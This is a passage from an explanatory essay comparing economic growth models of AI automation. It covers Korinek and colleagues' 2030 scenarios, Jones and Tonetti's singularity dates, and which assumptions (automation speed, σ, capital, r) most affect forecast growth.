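Raising automation from 15 to 20 percent brings the singularity forward by seven years. Fully automating software research brings it earlier than 20 percent automation everywhere does, even though the feedback is weaker. Software was already improving three times as fast as chips, so a feedback loop that runs mainly through software is faster.

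Jones and Tonetti's slow version has stronger feedback than the 10 percent case, yet it still takes centuries to approach 19 percent. This is because their formula amplifies population growth of 1 percent a year, whereas the simulation seems to amplify the progress in software and chips that human researchers would have made anyway.

A rough calculation supports this. If human effort alone kept software and chips improving at their starting rates, the AI workforce would grow by (110 + 37)/(1 − 0.75), or almost 600 percent a year. When machines do 10 percent of tasks, each 1 percent increase in the AI workforce eventually raises output by about 0.15 percent. Output would then grow by roughly 90 percent a year, nearly doubling.

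Human effort can't support such progress for long, though. With an r of 1 for software, sustaining it without any help from AI would require research input to grow by 110 percent a year. If human research in every sector grew by 1 percent a year, the same calculation would give output growth of about 6 percent. The finding that output doubles every year below the threshold therefore holds only while today's AI boom continues.

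The dates of the singularities depend on the starting growth rates in the same way. If software, chips and the rest of the economy all started out growing half as fast, every singularity would be twice as far away. It would take about 32 years in the 15 percent case and about 12 years with full software automation.

### Growth in 2030

Feedback hardly has time to take effect over a few years. Korinek and colleagues model the US economy until 2030 in three scenarios, which differ mainly in how much work AI does and how well it does it.

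| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human tasks done with AI in 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Fraction of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth in 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

In mid-2026, AI is used for an estimated 1.4 percent or so of human tasks. The extreme scenario therefore requires that share to rise roughly twentyfold in three and a half years. Its 15.4 percent growth comes from this rapid spread and would fade if the spread stopped. All three scenarios use σ = 0.5 and r = 0.35.

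Korinek and colleagues publish a formula for the solution, so it is possible to change one assumption at a time. The results below are for the extreme scenario and leave out unemployment. In the full model, unemployment lowers the GDP gain from 43 to 32 percent.

| Change | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | Average addition to growth since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | +43% | 6.0 points a year |
| AI does 15% of tasks instead of 30% | +19% | 2.8 |
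| Productivity gain of 49% instead of 123% | +34% | 4.9 |
| σ = 0.3 | +42% | 5.8 |
| σ = 0.8 | +47% | 6.4 |
| Capital harder to obtain | +29% | 4.2 |
| Unlimited capital at today's return | +58% | 7.6 |

Halving the share of tasks that AI takes over more than halves the gain. Changing σ has little effect because the economy is far below the ceilings discussed earlier. Those ceilings assume that machines can do an unlimited amount of work, whereas here AI roughly doubles productivity on 30 percent of tasks.

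r matters even less by 2030. In the full version of the extreme scenario, technology ends up only 0.6 percent above its path without AI, because extra research takes decades to have its full effect. The model also leaves out any effect of research on AI itself, which Korinek and colleagues acknowledge probably makes this number too low.

Capital has a larger effect. The main assumption is that capital grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in its rental price. The "harder to obtain" row lowers the 3 percent to 1 percent. Even the main assumption is generous. In the extreme scenario, the economy would need 56 percent more capital by 2030 than it would without AI, and the extra capital is worth about two years of GDP. Building it between mid-2026 and 2030 would take roughly half of GDP every year, on top of normal investment.

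Korinek and colleagues concede that this is more than Americans would save in five years at historical rates. They argue that data centres can draw on money from the whole world and take only a year or two to build. Access to worldwide funding helps one country much more than it helps the world as a whole, so the 15.4 percent figure is a poor guide to how fast world output could grow by 2030.

A survey asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. With each person's answers as inputs, the model's median growth rate for 2030 was 5.3 percent, and the middle half of the results ran from about 3 to 10 percent. σ and r were the same for everyone, so this range came from differences in what people expected of AI and the job market.

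### The published forecasts side by side

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts in which AI adds from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth. It traces the range to three disagreements: whether AI can do work whose success is hard to measure, such as diagnosing a patient; how much regulation and habit will slow its use; and whether it can automate research. The first two concern the automated share f and how fast it rises, and the third determines whether there is any research feedback.

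AI Frontiers makes a misleading comparison when it describes a 25-fold difference between Acemoglu's forecast of 0.71 percent and Anton Korinek's scenario of 18 percent. The 0.71 percent is a total productivity gain over ten years, while the 18 percent is growth in a single year. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year, Acemoglu's figure implies total growth of about 2.1 percent a year, so the two growth rates differ by a factor of about nine. The 18 percent also applies only after full automation, while Acemoglu's forecast is for a particular decade.

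The article also cites Goldman Sachs, which expects AI to add 1.5 points to annual productivity growth, and the OECD, whose models give barely 0.5. The article doesn't report r, σ or s for either forecast, so the table below omits both forecasts. A dash in the table means that an assumption plays no role or has no single value.

| Model | Headline growth | r | σ | Tasks that machines take over | Reinvestment | Growth at the start |
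|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | under 0.1 points a year extra | – | hardly matters | about 5% of the economy | – | – |
| Jones and Tonetti, past pattern | 2.5% in 2075 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 1.7% of the rest each year at first | 20% | 2.0% |
| Jones and Tonetti, computers | 9.6% in 2040 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 4% of the rest each year at first | 20% | 4.2% |
| Korinek and colleagues | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% in 2030 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 4%, 12% or 30% | rises with the return on capital | 2% |
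| Korinek and Suh | 18% | – | 0.5 | all | households choose | 2% |
| GATE, as Potlogea and Ho report it | over 20%, later over 30% | 1.25, software only | 0.61 | 30%, later 50–70% | 24% of world output in AI alone | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, capital alone | 30% before depreciation | – | – | all | 20% | – |
| Davidson and colleagues | singularity after 16 years | 1 for software, 5 for chips, 0.32 for the rest | 1 | 15% | – | 110% in software, 37% in chips |

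Jones and Tonetti's two versions use the same r, σ and s, and differ only in how fast machines improve and take over tasks. That difference alone changes the prediction from near-normal growth to a singularity around 2060. Other rows are harder to compare because several assumptions change at once. For example, GATE's growth rates are higher than those of Korinek and colleagues at the same automated share, but GATE also has a higher σ and far more investment.

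### Which assumptions matter most

The speed at which machines take over human tasks matters most for growth over the next few decades. At a σ of 0.3 and a stable capital share, automating 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year adds 2.4 percentage points to annual growth in income per person, and automating 20 percent adds 29 points. No other assumption changes the growth rate this much within the range that forecasters defend.

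σ comes second, but only if machine work becomes very abundant. In the earlier example where machines did 95 percent of tasks without limit and people stayed in their old jobs, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.61 raised growth over ten years from 14 to 58 percent a year. With the limited productivity gains of the 2030 scenarios, a similar change in σ adds well under one point.

The cost and supply of capital rank third. After full automation, they can make the difference between no growth and explosive growth, as in the example of AI worker prices. Before then, they affect the size of a boom but not whether one happens. In the extreme scenario for 2030, going from scarce to unlimited capital changes average annual growth by about three and a half percentage points, roughly as much as halving the share of tasks that AI does.

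The fourth assumption is the starting growth rate, which can move the date of explosive growth by decades but doesn't affect whether it happens. Jones and Tonetti's fast version assumes a starting rate about twice the long-run US rate. This assumption is easy to overlook because a starting rate looks like a description of the present.

r ranks below these for the economy as a whole, despite its central place in the debate. Changing it from 0.25 to 0.36 raises growth after 50 years by only about one percentage point in the slow version. The exceptions are chips and AI software, where improvements enlarge the AI workforce directly and faster progress leaves less time for other limits to take effect.

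Population growth has the smallest effect this century. In the slow version, a constant population would reduce growth after a hundred years from 4.6 percent to about 1.8 percent, and in the fast version it would delay the singularity by eight years. Over several centuries it matters much more, because if Φ stays below 1, which depends on r and σ, population growth determines whether the economy approaches 19 percent growth or stops growing.
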